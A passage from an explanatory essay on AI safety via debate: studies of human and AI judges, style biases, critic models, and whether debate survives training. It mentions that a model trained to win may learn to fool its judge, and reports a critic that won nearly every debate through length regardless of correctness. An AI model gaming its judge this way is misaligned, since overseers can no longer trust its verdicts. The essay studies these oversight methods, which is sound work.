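Guessing would give 50%, so the debates mostly undid false beliefs and left people only slightly better than chance. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Results were mixed when other AI models judged. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

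The style of an argument also influences human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates with known answers and found that changes in style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the results for AI judges vary so much. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the criticism as testimony rather than check it. Five combinations are too few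 to establish a rule, but developers can measure both conditions before they rely on a debate. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

Debate has to survive training as well, since a model that learns to win may learn to fool the judge. This is where Kenton and colleagues have the most encouraging result. They added a critic to the training that had gone wrong with the weaker judge alone. The model's accuracy then peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and it stayed near the peak for much longer. Training with the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

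(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its criticisms got longer and it won nearly every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. A short criticism may be enough for a school mathematics problem, but it leaves little room to explain what is wrong with a complicated safety argument.

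Bowkis and colleagues identify one further obstacle to using these methods for a safety assessment, which is that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement. An example is how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Splitting the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

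Putting the answers back together is harder. Debate works well for a chain of reasoning, because a critic can refute the whole argument by finding one bad step. But a safety assessment may combine forty studies, each of which provides some evidence of safety. In the example of the ten tests, a critic could examine every test and find no fault, because the error was in treating them as independent.

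Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could condense many studies into a few new, highly informative ones, which people would have time to check. Another agent would try to predict the original findings from the new studies, and its success would be the score. That would leave fewer results to combine, but a theory that all the original studies took for granted could easily carry over into the new ones. They also propose testing agents on sets of linked events. For example, an agent could estimate the chance that each of five banks will fail next year, and the chance that all five will. An agent that judged each bank well but multiplied the five probabilities together would make the same mistake as the reader who put the risk of scheming at 1 in 59,000.
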